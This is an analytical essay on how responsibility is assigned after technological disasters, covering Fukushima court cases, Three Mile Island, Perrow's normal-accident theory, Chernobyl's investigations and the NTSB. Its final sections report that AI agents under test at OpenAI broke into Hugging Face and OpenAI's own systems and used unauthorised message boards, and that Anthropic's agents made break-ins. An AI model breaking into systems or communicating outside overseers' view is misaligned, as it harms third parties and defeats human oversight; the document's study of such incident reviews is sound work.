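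That account described a system failure and named three guilty parties. But in his preface to the English summary, the chairman, the medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the disaster "made in Japan" and found its deeper causes in national habits such as obedience and a reluctance to question authority. He did not make this argument in the Japanese preface. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*, an industry report, then said that the commission had singled out no organisation, "but rather Japanese culture itself".

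The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected in the *Financial Times* that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it. His criticism is fair. TEPCO and Japan Atomic Power shared a national culture, but one postponed its tsunami defences and the other started building some. A cultural explanation also doesn't identify anything specific to change, whereas the commission's main conclusion identified the regulator's lack of independence. World Nuclear News misdescribed that conclusion, which was an easy mistake to make after reading Kurokawa's preface.

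### TEPCO changes its account

Three months later, in October 2012, TEPCO retreated and published a reform policy admitting that it had known its defences against natural disasters were insufficient. According to the AFP report *Japan's TEPCO admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012), the company said it had held back because of "a latent fear" that it would have to shut down its plants until it had installed new measures against severe accidents. It said it had also worried that new measures would suggest to people living near the plants that the existing measures were unsafe.

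These reasons are damaging because they have nothing to do with seismology. A company that avoids a precaution because it might look like an admission of danger will avoid it no matter how strong the evidence is. But TEPCO was explaining its attitude to severe accident measures in general, and did not say that Muto had sent the tsunami question to the civil engineers for the same reasons.

TEPCO went further in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (March 2013), which includes a root-cause analysis of the company's assumptions about tsunami height. TEPCO accepted that it shouldn't dismiss the accident as an unforeseeable natural disaster and that better preparation might have prevented it.

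TEPCO took a different position in court. When shareholders sued its former directors, it joined the case on the directors' side. It denied that anyone had explained an earlier tsunami estimate to the directors at a meeting in February 2008, though the estimate was in the papers handed out there. The judges did not believe the denial. The admissions of 2012 and 2013 helped TEPCO persuade the public that it had reformed, but conceding the same point in the lawsuit could have cost its former directors trillions of yen.

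### Foreseeability in court

Japanese courts have considered the warnings in four kinds of case, each with its own legal test:

| Case | What the claimants or prosecutors had to show | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuees against TEPCO | The accident caused their losses | TEPCO pays, whether or not it was at fault |
| Evacuees against the state | Proper regulation would have prevented the accident | State not liable (2022) |
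| Shareholders against former directors | The directors neglected a duty to the company | Liable (2022), then not liable (2025) |
| Criminal trial of three executives | Each one's negligence caused deaths and injuries, beyond reasonable doubt | Acquittals (final in 2025) |

The Supreme Court ruled on the state's liability in June 2022 without deciding whether the tsunami was foreseeable. The majority reasoned that if the regulator had ordered TEPCO to act, the company would probably have built a sea wall based on its 2008 calculation, and the actual tsunami would have got past it. The calculation partly supports this. It predicted that water would pour over the southern end of the site but reach only 9.3 metres directly in front of reactors 1 to 4. In 2011 the sea came over the front as well. One judge, Mamoru Miura, dissented at length, arguing that TEPCO could also have made the buildings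 watertight. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court applied the majority's reasoning "whether or not" the tsunami was foreseeable, according to the summary in the Ministry of Justice's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*.

In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court reached the opposite result about the directors, ordering Katsumata, Shimizu, Muto and another former executive, Ichiro Takekuro, to pay TEPCO the 13.321 trillion yen. The court found the 2002 assessment reliable enough to oblige them to order defences promptly, which it thought would very probably have prevented the accident. A fifth director was not held liable because he had taken up his duties too late for his orders to make a difference.

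The Tokyo High Court reversed this on 6 June 2025. It accepted that the directors did not have to foresee the wave that came, since any tsunami slightly above 10 metres could have caused a meltdown. But it then raised the standard of evidence, in four steps:

1. Directors have a duty to act only if the danger is concrete enough for them to recognise that duty.
2. A meltdown is so catastrophic that a company that recognises such a danger can't keep its reactors running while it builds defences.
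3. The directors would therefore have had to shut down Fukushima Daiichi, and probably its sister plant too. Together the two supplied about 23 percent of the electricity TEPCO's customers used.
4. To justify that, they needed evidence strong enough to persuade people who worried about power supplies and prices as well as people who worried about accidents.

The judges did not think the 2002 assessment was strong enough. They pointed to its C ratings, the disagreement among seismologists and the regulator's failure to insist on it. They added that nobody, including the engineers who wanted to build the wall, had felt the danger was urgent.

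The two courts disagreed more about how the directors should have responded to the warnings than about the warnings themselves. Evidence too weak to justify closing two power stations can still justify installing a watertight door. The High Court refused to consider doors on their own, because the normal practice before 2011 was to keep water off the site altogether. It also doubted that TEPCO could have finished the larger works by March 2011. Its reasoning is awkward because the worse the possible accident, the more drastic the response the court requires, and so the more evidence directors can demand before they have to act. The judges seem to have noticed this problem, because they said courts should hold nuclear directors to a stricter duty in future.

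In *東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), Japan's Green party (緑の党グリーンズジャパン) protested against the ruling, complaining that the directors had used disagreement among experts as a reason to take no precautions, despite having the 15.7-metre figure.

Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto, but a citizens' panel voted twice to have them tried. The charges concerned, among others, 44 hospital patients who died during the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted the men in 2019 because it doubted that the 2002 assessment was objectively reliable, according to the anti-nuclear group CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto on 5 March 2025, Katsumata having died the previous October. In 前田 (2025), *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, the criminal law scholar Masahide Maeda regarded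 the decision as expected, given earlier negligence cases.

An acquittal means only that prosecutors didn't prove a crime, and none of these courts found that the tsunami was beyond imagining.

TEPCO is still paying evacuees because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable without proof of fault. On 22 January 2026 the Supreme Court made eight high court rulings final, in cases that involved about 1,900 people by the figures in *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026), from Japan's science ministry, MEXT. TEPCO settled with another group in August, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). On 16 October the Sendai High Court ordered the company to pay compensation in a further case, according to *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Caixin (财新网). In May more than 22,600 people were still evacuees.

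## Operator error and system failure as rival explanations

Japan's parliamentary commission attributed the Fukushima disaster to failings in organisations and regulation, not to the competence of individuals. Companies and their critics had already argued over whether to blame individuals or the system after Three Mile Island. Nobody seriously disputes that the crew there cut back equipment that would have saved the reactor, but the two sides disagree about whether that mistake is enough to explain the accident or has causes that also need to be explained.

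### The accident step by step

Workers had spent hours trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies water for the plant's steam system. Walker describes what happened next:

1. At 4 a.m. the pumps in that equipment stopped, cutting off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's own cooling water. Backup pumps started, but someone had left two valves closed and no water got through.
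2. Three seconds later a relief valve opened to let out the rising pressure. After eight seconds the reactor shut itself down, though its fuel went on producing heat.
3. About ten seconds after opening, the relief valve should have closed. It stuck, and cooling water poured out.
4. After two minutes, two emergency pumps started automatically. They added about 1,000 gallons a minute, enough to replace the loss.
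5. After four and a half minutes, the shift foreman ordered one emergency pump off and the other cut back sharply.
6. At 5.14 and 5.41 the operators turned off the four main pumps that circulated water through the core, because the pumps were shaking so hard that people in the control room could feel it. The water level then fell below the top of the fuel.

The leak lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong and the crew closed a second valve. In the first 100 minutes, the crew could have kept the core covered by closing that valve, leaving the emergency pumps alone, or keeping the main pumps running.

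The operators cut the emergency water because they thought the system had too much. The control room had no gauge for the water in the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that holds water under a cushion of steam to keep the system's pressure steady. The relief valve sat on top of this tank, and as water rushed towards the open valve, the tank filled even though the pressure was falling. The operators were afraid of "going solid", which means letting the tank fill completely and losing the steam cushion.

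### The same facts told twice

The sociologist Charles Perrow recounts in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) how Babcock and Wilcox, the reactor's designer, explained the accident at a press conference two months after it happened. The company argued that one valve had failed, that the plant had a planned response to that failure, and that the event would have been trivial if the operators had followed the correct procedures.

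Much of the record from Three Mile Island supports the operator-error explanation. The emergency pumps worked until the crew overrode them, and the crew had other clues. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, thermometers at the core's outlet went past their 700°F maximum after about 32 minutes, and the operators blamed faulty instruments. Six minutes later they turned off pumps that had been draining the reactor building for almost half an hour, without asking where the water was coming from.

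But Babcock and Wilcox left out why the operators thought the relief valve was closed. A light on the control panel had gone out, but that light showed only whether current was going to the valve to open it. A gauge on the tank that collected the escaping water would have revealed the leak, but it was behind the seven-foot instrument panels. Meanwhile a horn was sounding and more than a hundred lights were flashing, and nothing distinguished the trivial faults from the vital ones. One operator, Craig Faust, later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel.

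Babcock and Wilcox also left out its own part in training the operators. It and Metropolitan Edison had both taught them to avoid going solid. Its training department maintained that operators also learned not to cut emergency water during a loss of coolant, but that rule was little use to a crew that didn't know it was losing coolant. The operators weren't unusually weak, either. The four men on duty had all trained in the nuclear navy, and the plant's operators as a group scored above the national average on the regulator's exams.

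The Essex Corporation, which studied the accident for the NRC, concluded that the errors came from poor equipment design, poorly presented information, and inadequate emergency procedures and training, not from deficiencies in the operators. People who prefer this account tend to say little about the thermometers and the flooded building. The new arrival's diagnosis also challenges their account, because it suggests that the instruments gave enough information for someone to find the leak. But he may have found it only because a fresh mind can drop a wrong theory more easily than people who have been acting on it for two hours.

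Perrow also warns that investigators mostly see the rule violations that ended badly, because operators who break a rule without causing an accident rarely attract attention. He calls most of the mistakes in such accidents "retrospective errors" because they looked like reasonable decisions until someone understood the accident.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

The best evidence against blaming the operators alone comes from another Babcock and Wilcox reactor, Davis-Besse in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open there on 24 September 1977, and the operators misread the signs and cut off the emergency cooling. One of them spotted the open valve after 22 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and it suffered no damage.

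Another crew had made the same mistake 18 months before Three Mile Island, cutting the emergency water too soon. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox saw the danger and drafted a memo warning every owner of such a reactor against it. The memo went to the department that dealt with customers, where staff worried that following it would make reactors "go solid", or fill completely with water. Perrow describes months of unanswered calls. An engineer finally caught the manager responsible, a Mr Karrasch, at the water cooler, and Karrasch said offhandedly something to the effect that there was no problem. The engineer couldn't tell whether he meant going solid or uncovering the core, and did not pursue it. The company sent out the warning soon after the accident at Three Mile Island.

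The NRC also missed its chance. Its investigators decided that the Davis-Besse incident had no lessons for other plants. James Creswell, a regional inspector, kept pressing the issue and met with two of the agency's commissioners in early March 1979. On 29 March, the day after the accident at Three Mile Island, one of them asked the staff for a report.

### Why Perrow thought some accidents inevitable

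*High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow as writing, "The system caused the accident, not the operators." He argued that certain technologies will produce accidents however hard everyone tries, which is a more radical claim than blaming bad management. He called these normal accidents, or system accidents. The word "normal" refers to the nature of the technology, and the accidents themselves may be rare.

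Perrow's theory rests on two properties of systems, which he defines in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. Interactive complexity means that separate failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so failures spread before anyone can stop them. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and the reason it fails is usually plain. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so the physics department can keep running when a lecturer is absent. Perrow thought nuclear plants had both properties to a dangerous degree.

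He assumes that no part, procedure or person is perfect, so small failures will happen. Engineers can guard against each one separately, but not against every combination. Staff at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves. Even 1,000 valves make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and the plant also had pumps, gauges and people. Most combinations are harmless, but nobody can test or train for them all. In a tightly coupled plant, the crew also has very little time to work out which combination it faces.

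Extra safety devices may not help, because each is one more part that can fail. In 1966, for example, fuel melted in the Fermi reactor after a piece of metal that engineers added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. Perrow concluded that society should redesign or abandon systems of this kind if a single accident could kill hundreds of people.

### Errors made long before the accident

Other researchers also looked behind the operators, but at organisations more than at technology. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of incidents involving AI agents, draw on three of them:

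- Barry Turner, a British sociologist, wrote in 1978 of an incubation period before a disaster, in which warnings pile up and nobody recognises what they mean. The 18 months between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island fit this well.
- James Reason, a psychologist, used the term latent conditions for weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system, sometimes years ahead. They do no harm until they line up with a local mistake or fault. The indicator light was one.
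- Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Staff at the American space agency had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made it easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

All three are open to hindsight bias, because reviews almost always find earlier warnings and faults. Perrow points out that hardly anyone then checks the plants that had the same faults but had no accident. Davis-Besse is stronger evidence than most because the same sequence of events had already happened there.

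Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares human operators to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation. Two weeks after Three Mile Island, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Twenty years later Mike Gray, who had co-written *The China Syndrome*, still argued in a documentary that without the operators "the plant would have saved itself". Gray was a critic of the industry, so this explanation doesn't depend on company publicity.

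Elish's later example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish accepts that the crew at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and a person in a crumple zone may deserve some of the blame. Elish objects to blaming that person for more than they could control.

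### What each explanation would change

Advocates use these explanations because each implies a different remedy. If the operators were at fault, the company can retrain or replace them and keep operating. If the control room misled them, every plant with a similar one needs changes. If managers ignored a warning, the regulator may want different managers. If the technology can't be made safe, it has to be abandoned. Perrow wanted readers to draw the larger conclusions. CAIDA, an internet research centre, reproduces a passage from the 1999 edition of his book in which he blames "systems that elites have constructed, and thus can be changed or abandoned".

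Owners have the opposite incentive. Perrow thought they would rather call an accident unique, a freak event for which nobody is liable. Failing that, they call it discrete, meaning one part or one person failed and the company has dealt with it. TEPCO's *soteigai* defence was the first kind of claim, and a software company makes much the same argument when it describes a failure as an edge case it has since fixed. The changes a company makes can reveal more than its explanation. While Babcock and Wilcox blamed the operators, it altered its reactors to depend less on the relief valve, and one of its officials was reluctant to say the change meant the original design had a problem.

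Campaigners who wanted nuclear plants closed even before the accident will like a theory that the plants can't be made safe.

### Objections to Perrow

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, has challenged the theory on its strongest case. His *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) argues that it was not, and that management failures, particularly in passing on information, readily explain the accident. Perrow answers that important warnings look no different from the rest until afterwards. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports a year. He also notes that the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant within months, and that experts changed them back to something close to the old ones.

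These are good reasons for Babcock and Wilcox to hesitate over the wording, but they don't explain why the company failed to tell its customers that a crew had misread a stuck valve and cut off the cooling. Hopkins's argument about this accident is stronger, because a letter might well have prevented it.

Perrow could still be right about the technology as a whole. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each of 70 reactors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year. The chance of at least one accident in 20 years would be 1 − 0.999^1,400, or about 75 percent. An accident somewhere would be likely even if better management could have prevented any particular one. But the same would be true of simple machines with the same accident rate, so the calculation doesn't show that complexity is to blame.

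The theory is also hard to test. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that its concepts are ill-defined and that it covers only a very small class of accidents. Perrow charted industries by complexity and coupling using judgement, without a scale for either. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years, and Chernobyl exploded two years later. He then decided that Chernobyl wasn't a normal accident, so the disaster fulfilled his prediction without supporting his theory.

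Engineers object to Perrow's fatalism. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, say that he considers only added backups as a way to make a system safer. Designers can also remove a dangerous material, simplify the system or loosen its coupling. Perrow partly conceded this when he wrote that people might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable.

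A group known as high-reliability researchers studied organisations that did hazardous work but had good safety records, including American air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. The organisational scholar Karlene Roberts proposed counting how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and classing it as high-reliability if the count was in the tens of thousands. The researchers credited generous backups, constant learning from near misses, and leaders who gave safety the same priority as performance.

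Dulac and colleagues also criticise the high-reliability school. They say that almost any organisation still in business would pass Roberts's test, and that landing on a carrier has a relatively high accident rate. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft well apart, so it isn't tightly coupled. If so, its record doesn't refute Perrow, but it does suggest that good design can take a system out of the category he considers dangerous.

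### When nobody is to blame

Perrow argues that in a pure system accident nobody, including the managers, did anything seriously wrong. This view protects operators from unfair blame, but it would also suit an executive who had cut the maintenance budget. Hopkins observes that explaining accidents as management failures protects front-line staff just as well, while still holding their bosses responsible.

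In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) attributed Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* spill, BP's spill and Fukushima to management failures, arguing that complexity and coupling had made these disasters worse but had not caused them. Admirers have often missed this distinction. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) declared that Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* had borne out his warnings "perfectly". Perrow was not always clear himself, and his 2011 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists linked Fukushima to normal accidents. The term "system failure" is also unclear when applied to Chernobyl. Soviet officials first blamed the operators, while later findings put far more weight on the reactor's design, and the term can mean anything from physics to a ministry's secrecy. Advocates who use it should say which decisions they mean and who made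 them.

Blame-free investigations, which let staff describe their mistakes without fear of punishment, involve the same tension. They are useful because only the people involved may know that a gauge was hard to see or that everyone skipped a certain check, and those people will keep quiet if they could lose their jobs for telling the truth. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the scheme doesn't protect them in cases involving a crime or an accident. Anthropic has invoked a similar idea of blameless review when explaining its AI agents' break-ins.

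Victims may reasonably see such a promise as letting people off. Future witnesses will say less if investigators hand their interviews to a prosecutor, but keeping the interviews secret may deprive the injured of their best evidence. A common compromise is to protect people who make honest mistakes and punish those who are reckless. Someone still has to decide which is which, and if the company decides, it may be judging the people who run it.

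It helps to separate the duty to prevent the next accident from blame for the last one, as Lemieux and Abouzeid do for AI agents. A company can accept that duty, and pay compensation, without singling out an employee. But senior people have a weaker claim to protection from blame than operators do, because they had more information, more time and more power to change things. Karrasch told the presidential commission that the Davis-Besse memo had been a low priority. Perrow thought he was right, and that everyone at Babcock and Wilcox had done what they were supposed to do. Even if that clears Karrasch, whoever set the priorities could still be to blame.

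## How official inquiries assign blame

Karrasch's remark that the Davis-Besse memo had been a low priority is on record because a presidential commission questioned him about it. Babcock and Wilcox had little reason to volunteer this information, and journalists and campaigners could not have compelled its engineers to testify.

An inquiry with legal powers can get documents and witnesses that outsiders can't. It can also hire engineers to check what the witnesses claim, which matters when the company employs most of the people who understand the equipment. Its members publish a single report that everyone has to cite or dispute, so the company and its critics at least start from the same facts.

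Members of an official inquiry are not necessarily neutral. The government that appoints them may itself have failed to prevent the disaster, and it can leave awkward questions out of the terms of reference, the written list of questions the members must answer. Investigators who depend on one party for evidence tend to adopt that party's account, and a deadline may make them stop before important evidence arrives. Inquiries also differ in their power to obtain evidence. The commission on BP's spill could not issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or produce documents, because the Senate never passed a bill to grant it that power. The Fukushima commission could call on the Japanese parliament's powers to demand evidence.

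Funding may matter less than control over the text. Walker wrote his history of Three Mile Island for the NRC, yet in the preface he described his biases as "self-imposed".

### The Kemeny Commission

President Jimmy Carter set up the commission on 11 April 1979, two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its chairman was John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Only two of its 12 members were nuclear specialists: Thomas Pigford, a professor of nuclear engineering, and Theodore Taylor, a physicist who had designed nuclear weapons. The others included the governor of Arizona, a union leader, an electronics executive, the head of a conservation group, a sociologist, and Anne Trunk, who lived in Middletown, the nearest town to the plant.

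Carter asked the Three Mile Island commission to examine the technical causes, the utility's role, the emergency response, the NRC's oversight of the plant, and how well the public had been informed. He didn't ask it whether the country should use nuclear power. In May Congress gave the commission the power to issue subpoenas and take evidence under oath, and its staff took more than 150 formal depositions.

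The Kemeny Commission (1979) had six months from its first meeting in late April, and it sent President Carter its final report on 30 October. Engineers did not get a camera into the reactor until 1982, so the commissioners wrote without knowing that about half the core had melted. This probably weakened their account of the accident's severity more than their account of its causes, because most of the evidence about the operators was in the control-room records.

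The Kemeny Commission, in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, traced the accident to "human, institutional, and mechanical failures". It found that operators, engineers and supervisors had taken some improper actions and turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident, but that their training had left them unprepared. It also found that unclear procedures, a badly designed control room, and organisations' failure to learn from earlier incidents had contributed to the operators' mistakes. With so many deficiencies, the commission wrote, an accident like this was "eventually inevitable".

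Perrow's theory of normal accidents began as a paper for the presidential commission on Three Mile Island. Cora Marrett, a sociologist on the commission, had asked him to comment on the hearings. Perrow and the commissioners both called the accident inevitable, but they meant different things. The commissioners thought people had left correctable faults in place, whereas Perrow thought some accidents would happen even if everyone did their job well.

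The commissioners criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) just as harshly. NRC staff had concentrated on sudden large pipe breaks, in which automatic equipment has to respond within seconds. They had paid much less attention to small leaks, which are more likely and can go on for hours, so the outcome depends on how well operators understand what is happening. The commissioners thought the staff had come to believe the plants were already safe enough. They concluded that the NRC, as it then stood, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety, and recommended replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator.

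The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident, judged that the plant's operator, Met Ed, lacked the expertise and staff to run it properly. It told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and in December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to do so. President Carter replaced the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and strengthened the position, but he kept the agency's five-member structure.

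The commissioners voted on several versions of a moratorium on new reactor construction permits, but none received the seven votes needed for a majority of the 12. Instead, they recommended that the regulator review safety improvements, the company's competence and local emergency plans before granting each new licence. They set out their disagreements in separate statements, including one that six commissioners signed jointly, according to the record of a U.S. congressional hearing at which Kemeny and seven colleagues testified.

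### One report, two sets of quotations

The commission said the main problems were "people-related problems and not equipment problems". The commissioners explained that by "people-related" they meant the whole system that built, ran and regulated the plants, as well as the operators. Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* put part of the phrase in its headline. Without the commissioners' explanation, the phrase seems to blame the operators and clear the reactor, so supporters of nuclear power could use it to defend the technology.

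Opponents could quote the commission's low opinion of the NRC and its demand for "fundamental changes" in both the agency and the industry. Both camps could use the passage in which the commissioners said their findings neither showed by themselves that nuclear power was too dangerous to expand nor suggested that the country should press ahead with it.

In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, Ralph Nader, whom Teller had tried to rebut, accused the commissioners of carefully avoiding clear answers and observed that the nuclear industry was relieved. His criticism is fair on the moratorium, the decision that mattered most to both camps. It is less convincing on the causes, since the commissioners named the utility, the reactor's designer and the regulator, and explained what each had done wrong. Twelve people with different politics will often agree only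 on wording that each can read in their own way, and the commissioners' unanimous wording let anyone quote just the half that suited them.

### The first account of Chernobyl

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no power to send investigators into Chernobyl or to question anyone there. This United Nations body also promotes nuclear power, so its mission would suffer if the public decided reactors were unsafe. The Soviet Union offered information on 9 May 1986, while the agency's director general, Hans Blix, was visiting Moscow. On 21 May the agency's board called a meeting of experts and asked for the results before its September meetings, according to a director general's statement published by the IAEA.

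The experts met in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. Gittus, a British delegate, writes in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting* that the audience filled two rooms and that television crews attended the opening speech. The Soviet delegation brought a long working document, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), which drew on the conclusions of the Soviet government's own commission.

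The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) and the Soviet experts then wrote up the findings in the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. The agency describes it as an "agreed report". The Soviet government, whose reactor had exploded, supplied nearly all the evidence and helped write the conclusions.

In this account, the operators caused the disaster by breaking one rule after another. They were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power fell much too low, and to raise it they pulled out nearly all the control rods. They also switched off several automatic protections so the test could go ahead. INSAG mentioned the reactor's unstable physics, but mostly as a hazard that a disciplined crew would have avoided.

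### What the reactor's design contributed

Two features of the reactor's design put the Chernobyl crew in far more danger than they knew. One was that the reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam. A reactor runs on neutrons, particles that split uranium atoms and release more neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium much more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a material that slows them down. In the usual Western design that material is the cooling water, so the reaction dies down if the water boils away. At Chernobyl, graphite blocks slowed the neutrons, and the water mostly absorbed neutrons that could otherwise have split atoms. Steam absorbed fewer of them, so boiling sped up the reaction, and the extra heat boiled more water. Engineers call this a positive void effect, a void being a bubble of steam.

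The other feature was in the control rods. Each rod contained a material that absorbs neutrons, so lowering it should have slowed the reaction. But a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part, and when the rod was fully raised this graphite sat in the middle of the core with water underneath it. An emergency shutdown then went like this:

1. The rod started down, and its graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core.
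2. That part of the core lost a material that absorbed neutrons and gained one that didn't, so its power rose.
3. Only later did the absorbing part get far enough down to slow the reaction there. The whole journey took about 18 seconds.

Lowering the rods increased the reactor's power only slightly if just a few had been raised. On the night of the accident nearly all of them were up, and the crew lowered them together by pressing the emergency button. The rise in power boiled more water, which raised the power again. The emergency shutdown system may have contributed to the explosion.

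### The revision of 1992

Soviet experts first publicly acknowledged the control-rod effect at another conference in Vienna in 1987. In 1991, a commission working for the Soviet safety regulator, led by former Chernobyl engineer Nikolai Shteinberg, finished a study that provided much more evidence. A second group of Soviet specialists had reworked the calculations, and INSAG printed both studies with its revised account, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7.

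The new material included a warning much like the one from Davis-Besse. In 1983, while starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania, specialists had seen the power rise as the rods went in. The reactor's designers told other plants about it and promised to restrict how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but never did.

INSAG also dropped or weakened several of its charges against the crew. No rule had forbidden them to run the reactor at such low power, and switching off the emergency cooling had probably not affected the outcome. They had broken a rule that turned out to be vital, which set the minimum number of rods in the core. But nobody had told them that the rule protected against an explosion, and the control room had no convenient display of the number of rods.

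INSAG-7 put much more weight than INSAG-1 on the design of the reactor and its rods. It also blamed poor safety culture (the habits and priorities that decide how seriously an organisation takes danger) at the plant and among the reactor's designers and regulators. INSAG still considered the operators' critical actions badly judged. The IAEA maintains that INSAG stands by its general conclusions of 1986 about the causes. That is defensible as to which causes it listed, but INSAG-1 gave readers a very different idea of which ones mattered most. INSAG also admitted that nobody knew for certain what had started the final surge.

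The first story lasted partly because outsiders had nothing to check it against. It also suited the Soviet institutes that had designed the reactor and now advised on the investigation. The country had more than a dozen other reactors of the same type, and officials who admitted the design was at fault would have had to explain why those were still running. In 1987 a Soviet court convicted six people from the plant, which made the operators' guilt official. Western nuclear companies had little reason to object, since they could blame either reckless Soviet operators or a Soviet design they didn't use. Meanwhile, Soviet engineers quietly altered the control rods in the other reactors and made the rods drop faster, just as Babcock and Wilcox had modified its reactors while blaming the crew at Three Mile Island.

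Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and one of the six who went to prison, disputed even INSAG's revised technical account of the minutes before the explosion. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, an article for the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov (1995) rejected in particular the idea that a high flow of cooling water had caused boiling right at the bottom of the core, and complained that he had pointed out this mistake to the IAEA in 1987. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but INSAG had relied in 1986 on the account of the designers, who had a similar interest in blaming him.

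### Permanent accident investigators

Kemeny and his colleagues had to recruit a staff and wait for Congress to give them powers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, already has a staff and legal powers when a crash happens. It is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, so it can criticise that agency. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Its investigators can issue subpoenas and take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders.

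The board still depends on the industry for expertise. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and others to help gather facts, but excludes their lawyers and insurers. Its own members determine the probable cause. The companies can submit their own analyses, so their attempts to persuade the board are at least on the record.

American law also bars lawyers from using any part of the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages. Courts admit the factual records that individual investigators compile, such as measurements of the wreckage, but a jury doesn't hear the board's opinion on the cause. This gives companies less reason to fight over the report's wording. But injured passengers and bereaved families have to pay experts to prove again what the board may already have established.

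A permanent investigator has another advantage in disputes over edge cases. The NTSB's staff see hundreds of accidents and incidents, so they can recognise a fault they have met before, while a temporary commission studies one disaster and can only guess how typical it was. Tillerson made this complaint about the commission on BP's spill. But the NTSB can't fine anyone or write rules; it can only make recommendations, which the regulator may reject.

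### The terms of the OpenAI review

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI ran its own investigation under its Safety and Security Committee and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check the findings (OpenAI, 2026). It also brought in two nonprofit research groups, METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. On 26 August, OpenAI published 37 pages and the outside researchers published 91 (Fortune, 2026).

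Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually frank about the terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of one of its models. They planned to spend two days at the company's offices but spent six, because OpenAI twice invited them back to look at more data. They revised their account substantially each time.

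OpenAI chose the period the inquiry would examine, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards in training, which went back to May, and the later part of their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was fair, but its answer could help a company present an incident as an edge case. The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the quality of the company's own investigation.

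METR had earlier described what a thorough independent investigation would need, according to The Decoder. The team at OpenAI got some of it:

| What METR thought necessary | What the team had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | No access to the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
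| Interviews with staff | Discussions with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

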